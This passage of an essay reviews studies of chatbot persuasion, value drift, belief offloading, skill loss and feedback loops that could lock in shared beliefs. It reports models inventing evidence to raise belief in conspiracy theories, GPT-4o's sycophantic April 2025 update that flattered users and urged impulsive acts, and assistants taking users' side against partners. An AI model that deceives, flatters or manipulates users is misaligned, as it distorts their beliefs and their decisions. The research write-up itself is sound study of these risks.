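The longest-lasting effect comes from an experiment on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo talk with 2,190 Americans about a conspiracy theory each of them believed and give them evidence against their own version of it. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* reports that belief fell by about 20% and that people also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed. The effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months", according to the paper as quoted by Nieman Lab.

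Chatbot conversations also change political opinions, but the effect partly fades. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 UK adults, in conversations averaging nine minutes. GPT-4o shifted people's agreement by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

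Voters' choice of candidate is harder to influence. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* by Lin and colleagues, in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that increase remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point in vote choice. In Massachusetts, where the model argued about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits.

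By late 2024 most Americans had held a view of Trump for years, while few had thought much about the legal status of psychedelics. How someone ranks values such as achievement and benevolence is probably more like their view of Trump, since they have been acting on that ranking for most of their life.

The differences in persistence may also have a simple explanation. A person who learns that a piece of evidence for a conspiracy theory is false has little reason to believe it again, while someone whose opinion of a tax has shifted will keep hearing from people who disagree.

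These figures also imply a limit on how much repeated conversations could shift someone's opinion. If a person had a persuasive conversation about the same policy every month, each one moved them by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survived to the next, the total shift would level off at about 17 points just after a conversation and 7 points just before the next. That is a substantial change, but it would require a chatbot that argues for the same side every month and presumably doesn't run out of new arguments.

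### More facts, less accuracy

The most persuasive chatbots in these experiments worked mostly by giving people a lot of information. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions, including storytelling, moral reframing (fitting the argument to the listener's moral outlook) and deep canvassing (a method that relies on listening and personal stories). Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. It was 27% more persuasive than just telling the model to be as persuasive as possible, while moral reframing and deep canvassing were less persuasive than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a shift in opinion of about 0.3 points.

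Tailoring the argument to the person, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points of persuasion. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with about 1.6 points more. But two versions of GPT-4o, which probably differed only in their later training, were 3.5 points apart. A company could therefore make its assistant considerably more persuasive through a routine update, perhaps without meaning to.

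The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. According to Vargiu and Nai, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model using every method at once could shift opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed, but would get more facts wrong. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The errors more likely arise because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of accurate ones. In the *Nature* study, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country, although they were instructed to stick to the facts.

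Evidence is mixed on whether conversation itself makes AI more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The Hackenburg results are probably the better guide because the experiments were very large, but a longer exchange also has room for more facts.

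A newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. It matched AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. But the AI wrote almost 300 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, it tied with debaters who had practised against it.

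The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. So it can affect what people do as well as how they answer surveys.

### Mercier's case that people resist persuasion

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks even a superhuman AI wouldn't be that persuasive, a view that features in 80,000 Hours' *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*. Mercier has long argued that people are much less gullible than we tend to assume. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, ask whether the speaker is competent and honest, and want good reasons before they accept something surprising. If so, greater intelligence adds less to a speaker's persuasiveness than one might expect, because listeners still make these checks. This would also explain why most advertising and propaganda achieves so little.

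People generally responded to a chatbot's reasons and evidence more than to stories or flattering personalisation. Their views of candidates they already knew well changed little. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less effective at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased.

Two studies still suggest that the arguments account for most of the effect. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that a model could weaken these beliefs even when people thought it was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite being recognisable as AI.

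The evidence that is hardest for Mercier to explain comes from chatbots that lie. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model that was allowed to make things up then argued for or against the theory. If people could tell good evidence from bad, the model should have been much better at weakening false beliefs than at strengthening them.

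In the first experiment, belief in a conspiracy theory rose by an average of 13.6 points out of 100 when GPT-4o argued for it and fell by 12.1 when GPT-4o argued against it. People rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and trusted AI more afterwards. One participant was 49% sure that the government controls people's behaviour with chemtrails, and 99% sure after GPT-4o supplied some invented evidence. A second conversation, which corrected the false claims, lowered this to 10%.

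Mercier could fairly point to that last number, because corrections left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. People were also much less willing to spread what the chatbot had told them. Arguments against a conspiracy theory changed what people said they would post on social media far more than arguments for it did. Changes of mind of 40 points or more were about twice as common when the model argued against the theory. Participants had also picked theories they already found half-plausible, so they had few beliefs that would have made them suspicious.

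But the corrections came immediately, from the same sort of chatbot, and people outside an experiment can't count on that. The experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without correction, because it would have been unethical to leave people with them.

The checks Mercier describes seem to work on reasons but not on facts that people can't look up mid-conversation, so it matters a lot whether the model lies. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, partly because it sometimes argued against them. It could still mislead people by selecting true facts that supported a false conclusion. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points when told to, whereas GPT-5.2 mostly refused and lowered it by 14 points.

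Mercier's case is strong against the idea that a clever enough chatbot could talk anyone into anything. It is weaker against value drift, because people check claims, and values can drift without anyone making a claim. A chatbot's answer can mention someone's career first, and at greater length, without containing anything false or even surprising. The participants in the study by Rahman and colleagues had no conclusion to reject, but their values still shifted.

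These results also may not all be typical of ordinary use. The researchers paid people to take part, and participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Outside an experiment, most people could close the chat window. But someone who asks a chatbot for advice has chosen to listen and isn't expecting it to try to persuade them.

### Which way ordinary models lean

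For everyday use to shift values across a population, ordinary models would have to favour certain values consistently without anyone telling them to. The largest study of what a model says to its users is *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers took 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the roughly 308,000 that called for judgement rather than just facts. They then had Claude label the values in each one so that no employee had to read people's chats.

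The most common values were helpfulness (in 23% of these conversations), professionalism (23%), transparency (17%), clarity (17%) and thoroughness (14%). These are mostly standards for doing a job well. A user who absorbed them might write clearer emails, but what they care about in their personal life wouldn't necessarily change.

The values Claude expressed were more personal when the subject called for it. In relationship advice, it was unusually likely to bring up "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect". If a woman were thinking of missing her cousin's wedding, a reply that focused on boundaries would probably make it easier for her to stay away, and one that focused on respect might make it harder. We can't tell from the labels which consideration tended to carry more weight.

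When users expressed a value, Claude supported it about two times out of three. It supported users' values in about 43% of the conversations and resisted them in 5.4%, while in roughly another third users expressed no value. In a fifth of the supportive conversations, Claude expressed the same value as the user. Most of the resistance came when users wanted help with something harmful.

This pattern would tend to strengthen people's existing values rather than move everyone in the same direction. Huang and colleagues leave open whether such mirroring is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy. Their study is also limited because a model trained to be helpful may be prone to detecting helpfulness, and because the Claude models in it are now well out of date.

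Other research does find that models lean towards the same values. Rahman and colleagues cite about a dozen studies, most of them audits that gave commercial models value questionnaires or moral dilemmas. The answers consistently resembled the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which tend to put more weight on autonomy and achievement than other societies do. This held when researchers reworded or translated the questions, or told the model to play a different character. Some of the same literature also finds that models partly mirror the user, so the two patterns probably coexist.

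Rahman and colleagues suggest that this lean explains why all three of their models moved people towards personal goals. They may be right, since the companies train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. A simpler one is that every dilemma came from someone whose own plans conflicted with other people's needs, and a longer discussion of any kind might have made those plans seem more important. Repeating the experiment with a model that consistently stresses duty to family could help test this. If people still moved towards achievement, the models' own values would not be the cause.

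Repeating the study outside the United States would be just as useful. The models already resemble the kind of society the American participants came from, so those participants had comparatively little room to shift. People in India or Nigeria might shift further, as Indian writers' descriptions of Diwali did when they used a writing assistant. Or they might shift less, if the model infers their values from how they describe the problem and reflects those values back.

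## Users who let an assistant judge for them

Few people seem to hand over their judgement to a chatbot completely. In a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, about 1 in 2,100 showed signs that the user routinely left moral judgements to the model. But users tended to rate conversations of this kind above average, so a company that trains its models on users' approval could end up encouraging such reliance.

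### When relying on an expert makes sense

Nobody can check everything they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) gives the example of believing that smoking causes lung cancer without having seen the evidence. He argues that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, although many philosophers treated it as the core of being rational.

Suppose a doctor has good evidence that a scan won't help the woman with the sore knee. She has none of this evidence, but she has good reasons to think the doctor does, such as the doctor's training. According to Hardwig, this gives her a good reason to believe the scan won't help. This reason is odd because it concerns the doctor and adds nothing to the evidence about knees. But if she read about knees for an evening and overruled the doctor, her new belief would probably be less reliable. She could ask a second doctor, but then she would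 depend on two doctors instead of one.

Hardwig also describes when deference stops working. The chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. Deference also fails if the layperson can't tell who the experts are, or if the best experts disagree. The argument covers only questions on which there is evidence.

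By this standard, it can be reasonable to rely on an assistant for advice about the knee. Its answer draws on the work of people who have the evidence, and she may know that its medical answers are usually right. She has less reason to rely on it when deciding whether to go to her cousin's wedding. She might learn from research how much a promotion would raise her pay, but not how much her cousin matters to her, and she knows more about that than any assistant. She could still ask for advice, as she might ask a friend, but the assistant's recommendation alone would be a poor reason to miss the wedding.

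The exception for experts with a stake in the answer may also apply to an assistant that a company has trained to please users. Such an assistant is rather like a doctor who earns more when patients like the diagnosis. Hardwig points out that this kind of bias matters more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the arguments for themselves.

### From getting help to handing over a belief

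*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) distinguishes delegating research to an AI from offloading a belief to it. People delegate research when they ask for the arguments for and against a policy and then make up their own minds, and they offload a belief when they accept a conclusion mainly because the AI endorsed it.

Belief offloading occurs when a person adopts a belief because of what an AI said, acts on it or reasons from it, and continues to do so in later situations. Guingrich and colleagues treat offloading as a matter of degree, so a belief that meets only the first two of these conditions may count to some extent.

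In one of their examples, someone asks an assistant how to raise a problem with their partner. If the assistant only helps with the wording, the user has only delegated writing. But the assistant may add that the partner was inconsiderate. If the user then starts an argument because they now believe their partner doesn't respect them, and keeps interpreting the partner's behaviour that way, they have let the assistant form a belief for them that could affect the whole relationship. They may still feel that they reached it on their own.

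Guingrich and colleagues warn that this could lead to value drift, as people come to hold moral positions they neither chose nor examined. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't show how often this happens. The conditions are also so broad that someone who gives up smoking on a doctor's advice and never starts again meets all three. To separate that case from the worrying ones, we still need to ask, as Hardwig does, whether the person had good reasons to trust the source on that subject.

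People may not notice that they are relying more and more on an assistant. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) argues that fluent, agreeable answers can make users more confident without giving them better evidence. Confident users then ask narrower questions and check less. Each step is small, and the conversation is private, so nobody else is there to disagree. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest habits such as asking for the strongest counterargument, or stopping when you notice you keep rephrasing the same question. For serious decisions, they recommend waiting and checking at least one independent source. These are proposals for research, and the paper doesn't test them.

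### What 1.5 million Claude conversations contained

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of lost judgement in real use. They had Claude models classify about 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and summarise the patterns. They measured three risks:

- **Distorted beliefs:** the assistant confirms or invents something false. In a severe case, it might agree that the government is plotting against the user.
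- **Delegated value judgements:** the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong. A severe case might include a statement such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".
- **Outsourced personal decisions:** the user has the assistant make choices or write messages that depend on the user's values. In a severe case, this happens across many areas of life.

Anthropic's summary of the study gives the approximate share of conversations at each level.

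| Risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Delegated value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Outsourced personal decisions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Outsourced decisions were the most common risk at the moderate level and the rarest at the severe level. Quite a few people seem to let an assistant handle a particular decision, but very few seem to let it make most of their decisions.

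The value judgements that users delegated were often about other people. Users asked questions such as "am I wrong?", and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave. Users rarely objected. When users outsourced decisions, Claude often wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, and sometimes said how many hours to wait before sending them.

The risks were concentrated in personal topics. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations. The overall rates therefore understate the risk for someone who uses an assistant mainly for personal advice.

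Even low rates can add up to many conversations. If people have 100 million chatbot conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, and Claude's rates apply to all of them, about 76,000 a day would carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs. About 48,000 would involve severe delegation of value judgements, and about 17,000 would involve severe outsourcing of decisions. Fewer people would be involved, because someone who consults an assistant all day could have many of these conversations. Other companies' models may have quite different rates.

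The severe rates are also uncertain because of possible classifier errors. The classifier's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a moderate case rated as severe would count as agreement. Because severe cases are so rare, a few such errors can change their rate a lot.

The ratings also depend partly on how much judgement the user hands over, whether or not the advice is good. If someone with a violent partner repeatedly asks whether to leave and gets a firm yes, the conversation might be rated a severe case of delegated judgement. Sharma and colleagues accept that safety should come before autonomy in a crisis.

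Evidence of actual harm was less common. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, they had done something that didn't fit their own values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, typically with a comment like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues found no such case for value judgements in these 1.5 million conversations. But they could detect harm only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, and someone whose values had drifted would probably see nothing wrong. Their method is therefore least likely to detect changes in values.

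The risks also seem to have become more common. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which Anthropic released at about that time, can't fully explain the rise, because it took several months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. They may also have sent fewer complaints as models made fewer basic mistakes, making personal conversations a larger share of the sample. But a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those topics. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to any single cause.

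### Why training on approval can reward the wrong answers

In the same sample, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't really theirs. But users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't realised the beliefs were false.

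This matters because companies use ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score includes users' approval, and users like hearing that they are right, the model will learn to tell them so, even if nobody at the company intends it.

Something like this happened to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to the model added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

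Before the release, a few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but it did well on the standard tests and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reaction over the testers' doubts and finished releasing the update on 25 April. Two days later the problem was clear, and on 28 April the company began to restore the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

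OpenAI corrected this quickly because the flattery was obvious. A milder bias could pass the same tests and remain for years. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, worried that sycophancy might persist because people enjoy it.

Companies don't train models on approval alone, though. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement, and generated 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers the preference model scored highest didn't much change how often the answers took over the user's judgement. Training with this model probably wouldn't make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't solve it.

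Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Less flattery would help only partly, because many of these users wanted advice rather than praise, and Claude told them what to do.

Sycophancy may also push users in a consistent direction. On politics, its effects on the two sides may offset each other, but in a personal conflict the model gets only the user's account. If it usually takes the user's side, it will encourage many people to put their own interests ahead of a partner's or a cousin's, and these effects won't cancel out across users. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic models made people less willing to repair real conflicts. Rahman and colleagues observed a similar shift towards personal goals after a short chat. Neither study shows a lasting change in values.

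### What people can do after the AI is gone

People who let an assistant think for them might also become worse at thinking without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the US.

In the first experiment, one group worked on 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and the other group worked without help. The researchers had already given the model the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip a problem without losing any pay, so the researchers used skipping to measure how easily people gave up. The second experiment repeated this with an easy test beforehand, and the third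 used reading comprehension questions.

The table shows how both groups did on the final three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (could be chance) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

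The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying answers. The second experiment excluded people based on the easy test instead, and the effect on correct answers fell from *d* = 0.45 to 0.20.

How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. The groups had similar scores on the easy test, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in motivation.

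Part of the gap may also come from practice, since the people without AI had just worked through a set of problems themselves. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the final problems came immediately afterwards. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

Studies of learners have found a similar pattern. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about 1,000 high-school students. Compared with the control group, students who could use GPT-4 freely did 48% better on math practice problems but 17% worse on an exam without it. Liu and colleagues report that a version that guided students instead of just answering reduced the harm.

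Experienced adults can also learn less when they use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards (*d* = 0.74) and weren't significantly faster. Fan and colleagues (2025) studied 117 people and found that ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned.

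The experiment with undergraduates by Reyes and Contractor found the opposite. Students who had used AI while learning scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that this gain was roughly a quarter of what students learned in a session without AI. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, asking AI for explanations seemed to work better than having it do the task.

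Comparisons are harder to interpret when people choose whether to use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, while people who hadn't asked solved 3.86. The people who asked may already have been worse at the puzzles.

### Losing a skill and losing judgement

Losing a skill doesn't have to change what a person cares about. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That person still chooses where to go. Likewise, someone who forgets how to subtract fractions can use a calculator and still rank benevolence above achievement. None of the learning experiments described here measured values.

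Judgement does depend on some skills, though. To act on their values, people have to notice when two of them conflict, think of reasons the assistant left out, recognise false claims and have the patience to stay with a hard question. The people who skipped more problems after using AI may have lost some of that patience, but they had little reason to struggle with a fraction when their pay didn't depend on it. They would presumably put more effort into a decision about a cousin's wedding.

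*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to this kind of judgement. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news headlines and images were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and then judged new ones alone. The chatbot's help raised their accuracy by 21% on average. But by week four, their accuracy when they judged new items alone was 15.3% lower than at the start, mainly because they had become worse at spotting fakes.

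This decline is worrying, but the evidence for it is weak. Rani and colleagues compared participants with their own earlier results rather than with people who never used the chatbot, so tiredness or harder items might explain some of the decline. Each test had only four new items. Participants' accuracy before they talked to the chatbot in each session didn't change significantly, which would be surprising if they had lost skill in general. Even people who have become worse at spotting fake news may still know what matters to them.

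### When handing over a decision does no harm

Anthropic found no meaningful risk in the vast majority of the 1.5 million conversations it examined, and its study mostly measured the potential for harm. It also found that users usually handed over their judgement without Claude pressing them to.

People can have good reasons to let an assistant judge for them. Someone who is exhausted after a bereavement may want an assistant to decide which bill to pay first. Sharma and colleagues count deference as harmful only when it leads people to false beliefs, judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that go against their values.

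By that standard, an assistant can also help people live by their values. Someone who cares about honesty but dreads a difficult conversation might avoid it for years, then have it because an assistant suggested how to begin. That person would be acting on a value they already had. The same assistant might have a worse effect on someone who asked it whether honesty was worth the trouble.

There is less evidence that such advice improves people's lives. A 2025 randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues, cited by Sharma and colleagues, found that people readily followed an AI's personal advice but that it didn't improve their long-term well-being. But well-being isn't quite the right measure. If the woman goes to her cousin's wedding and loses the promotion, she may be no happier a month later and still be glad she went.

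## How models and their users could lock in shared beliefs

A chatbot can influence people who let it judge for them, and they can influence later models in turn, because companies train new models on what people write and which answers they prefer. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that small influences could compound in this loop until a whole population settled on the same false beliefs, without anyone seizing power or intending that outcome. They show mathematically how this could happen, but their evidence from real ChatGPT conversations is weak.

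### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose many people vaguely suspect that a scan helps with knee pain. They write about it online and give a thumbs-up to chatbot answers that agree. A company trains its next model on this material, and the new model recommends scans a little more firmly. A woman with a sore knee asks it for advice and treats the answer as a second opinion. Now more confident about scans, she says so on a forum, and her post helps train the model after that. Confidence in scans has grown at every step, although nobody has any new evidence that they help.

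The woman doesn't realise that the answer partly repeats what people like her have already said. The company makes the same mistake when it treats her post as fresh evidence of what people think, although the post partly repeats its own model's output.

Laboratory experiments suggest that AI can strengthen people's mistakes in this way. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, report a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in which interacting with AI amplified people's biases more than interacting with other people did. Participants were often unaware of the influence. However, the tasks were short and didn't test whether anyone's values changed.

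### The threshold for lock-in

In the model by Qiu and colleagues, a group of *N* agents tries to estimate an unknown number, such as the percentage of knee patients who benefit from a scan. One agent is an AI and the other *N* − 1 are people. In every round, each person makes a new measurement that is right on average but contains random error. People combine their own measurements with the AI's latest estimate, and the AI combines the estimates of all the people.

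"Trust" in this model is just the weight that one side gives to the other's evidence. The AI's trust in each person is λ₁, and each person's trust in the AI is λ₂. A trust of 0 means ignoring the other side's evidence, 0.1 means counting a tenth of it, and 1 means treating it as equal to one's own. The group settles on a false belief if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Suppose a group has one AI and 1,000 people, and each person starts with one unit of evidence. The AI counts a hundredth of each person's evidence (λ₁ = 0.01), so it collects 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 units. Each person then adds a twentieth of that (λ₂ = 0.05), or 0.5 units, to their own.

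This first return is useful because it contains other people's measurements. But people then pass the 0.5 units back to the AI as if they had found this evidence themselves. The AI then returns 0.25 units, which contain nothing new.

If people trust the AI three times as much, so that λ₂ is 0.15, the product is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.15 = 1.5, and each trip now returns more evidence than went in. The table shows the original unit's weight after each number of trips.

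| Trips round the loop | λ₂ = 0.05 (product 0.5) | λ₂ = 0.15 (product 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 |

Below the threshold, each repetition of old evidence adds less weight than the last while new measurements keep arriving, so the group still finds the right answer. Above it, old evidence gains weight with every repetition, while each round of new measurements adds the same amount. The earliest measurements soon outweigh all later ones. Since those early measurements contained random error, the group becomes more and more certain of a wrong number, and later evidence can't correct it.

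Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has zero chance of reaching the exact truth. In their simulations, the group's belief moved towards the truth when the product was 0.9, but all 15 runs ended on a false value when it was 1.1.

A false value may still be close to the true one, though. The proof doesn't show how large the error will be, and the average of 1,000 independent measurements is usually quite accurate. The danger would be greater if many people started with the same mistake, perhaps because they had read the same bad article. The model leaves this out because it treats people's errors as independent.

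### How realistic the assumptions are

Taken literally, the model would make lock-in almost unavoidable, because its threshold looks easy to cross. In a group of 100 people and one AI, lock-in only requires each person's trust in the AI and the AI's trust in each person to be slightly above 0.1. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each gave it a trust of 0.05, the model would predict lock-in as long as ChatGPT's trust in each user was above about one sixty-millionth.

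But each person presumably carries less weight in a model's training as the number of users grows. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust tends to shrink in larger groups, and point out that a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends. If an AI gave all its users together the same weight as its own evidence, λ₁ would be 1 ÷ (*N* − 1). The number of people would then cancel out, and lock-in would require λ₂ to be above 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Some users may trust it that much on medical facts, but probably few do on whether family matters more than a career.

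The result also holds in a version the paper includes where some people trust the AI more than others and their trust changes slowly. The important quantity is how much weight human feedback has in training compared with everything else a model learns from, and the paper doesn't estimate this for any real model.

The people in the model also never talk to each other. If they did, and trusted the AI as much as before, lock-in would be easier. A friend who had picked up the same view from a chatbot would seem to confirm it, so people would count the same evidence yet again. Conversations are more likely to help prevent lock-in if the friend has evidence from elsewhere, or if time with friends makes people rely less on AI.

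In the model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), people do talk to each other. Everyone has a fixed amount of trust to divide among their sources, so trusting AI more means trusting friends less. Each person receives only one piece of evidence, at the start. Beliefs always converge in this model, so the question is how close they end up to the average of everyone's original evidence.

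In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, AI's effect on shared beliefs depends on how quickly the AI updates. People in the model belong to a majority or a minority and mostly listen to their own group. An AI that updates too quickly learns people's current beliefs, which already reflect the majority's excessive influence, and feeds them back. Designers then can't weight the training data in a way that reliably improves on having no AI, unless they know in detail who talks to whom and who relies on the AI. If the AI updates slowly enough, some weightings do help.

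The make-up of the training data also matters in this model. When the majority is 67% of the population and both groups rely on the AI equally, the AI makes beliefs less accurate if the majority has more than 80% of the weight in training. Giving the minority extra weight doesn't always fix this, because it can overcorrect. Local AI systems, each trained on the people who know most about one topic, always make beliefs more accurate than they would be with no AI. Replacing them with a single global system makes beliefs about at least one topic less accurate.

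A loop between people and AI therefore doesn't have to end badly. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) uses a model of human thinking, data quality and AI capability, and also finds that people and AI can improve each other, reach a fragile balance or decline together, depending on the conditions.

### Facts, values and outside checks

People in the model estimate a number that has a true value, but moral questions may not have true answers. If there is no right way to rank achievement and benevolence, a group that converges on one ranking can't be wrong about it. But the group could still become more certain without any new reasons, and people with other rankings could become rare. Qiu and colleagues include such cases in their definition of lock-in. Their examples are the false belief that the sun goes round the earth and the harmful acceptance of slavery and racism.

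People may also be less protected from a loop on moral questions. In the model, everyone makes a fresh measurement in every round. A society gets no such regular evidence that it cares too much about achievement, although people do learn from regret and from watching how others' lives turn out. But many people are probably less willing to defer to an AI on a moral question than on a medical one, which would keep λ₂ low.

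Strong forces work against lock-in for facts. Journalists and scientists check claims against sources outside the loop. Companies also train models on tasks whose answers a computer can verify, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid. This training will correct a popular arithmetic mistake, however many users believe it. There is no such test for questions of value, such as whether to miss a cousin's wedding. If the loop matters, it will probably matter most for values and for facts that are hard to check.

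### A simulation with 100 artificial users

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with opinions instead of numbers. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them. One of the four topics was whether population decline would be good for younger generations. The same model played an authority, which read the group's opinions and gave its own. The simulated people consulted the authority and updated their opinions over many rounds.

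On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. One topic was whether people would remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not stepping down after a cancer diagnosis. Opinions were initially divided, averaging about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but after 200 rounds almost all were around 0.9. The authority's only information was the group's opinions, so it had no independent evidence to justify the shift.

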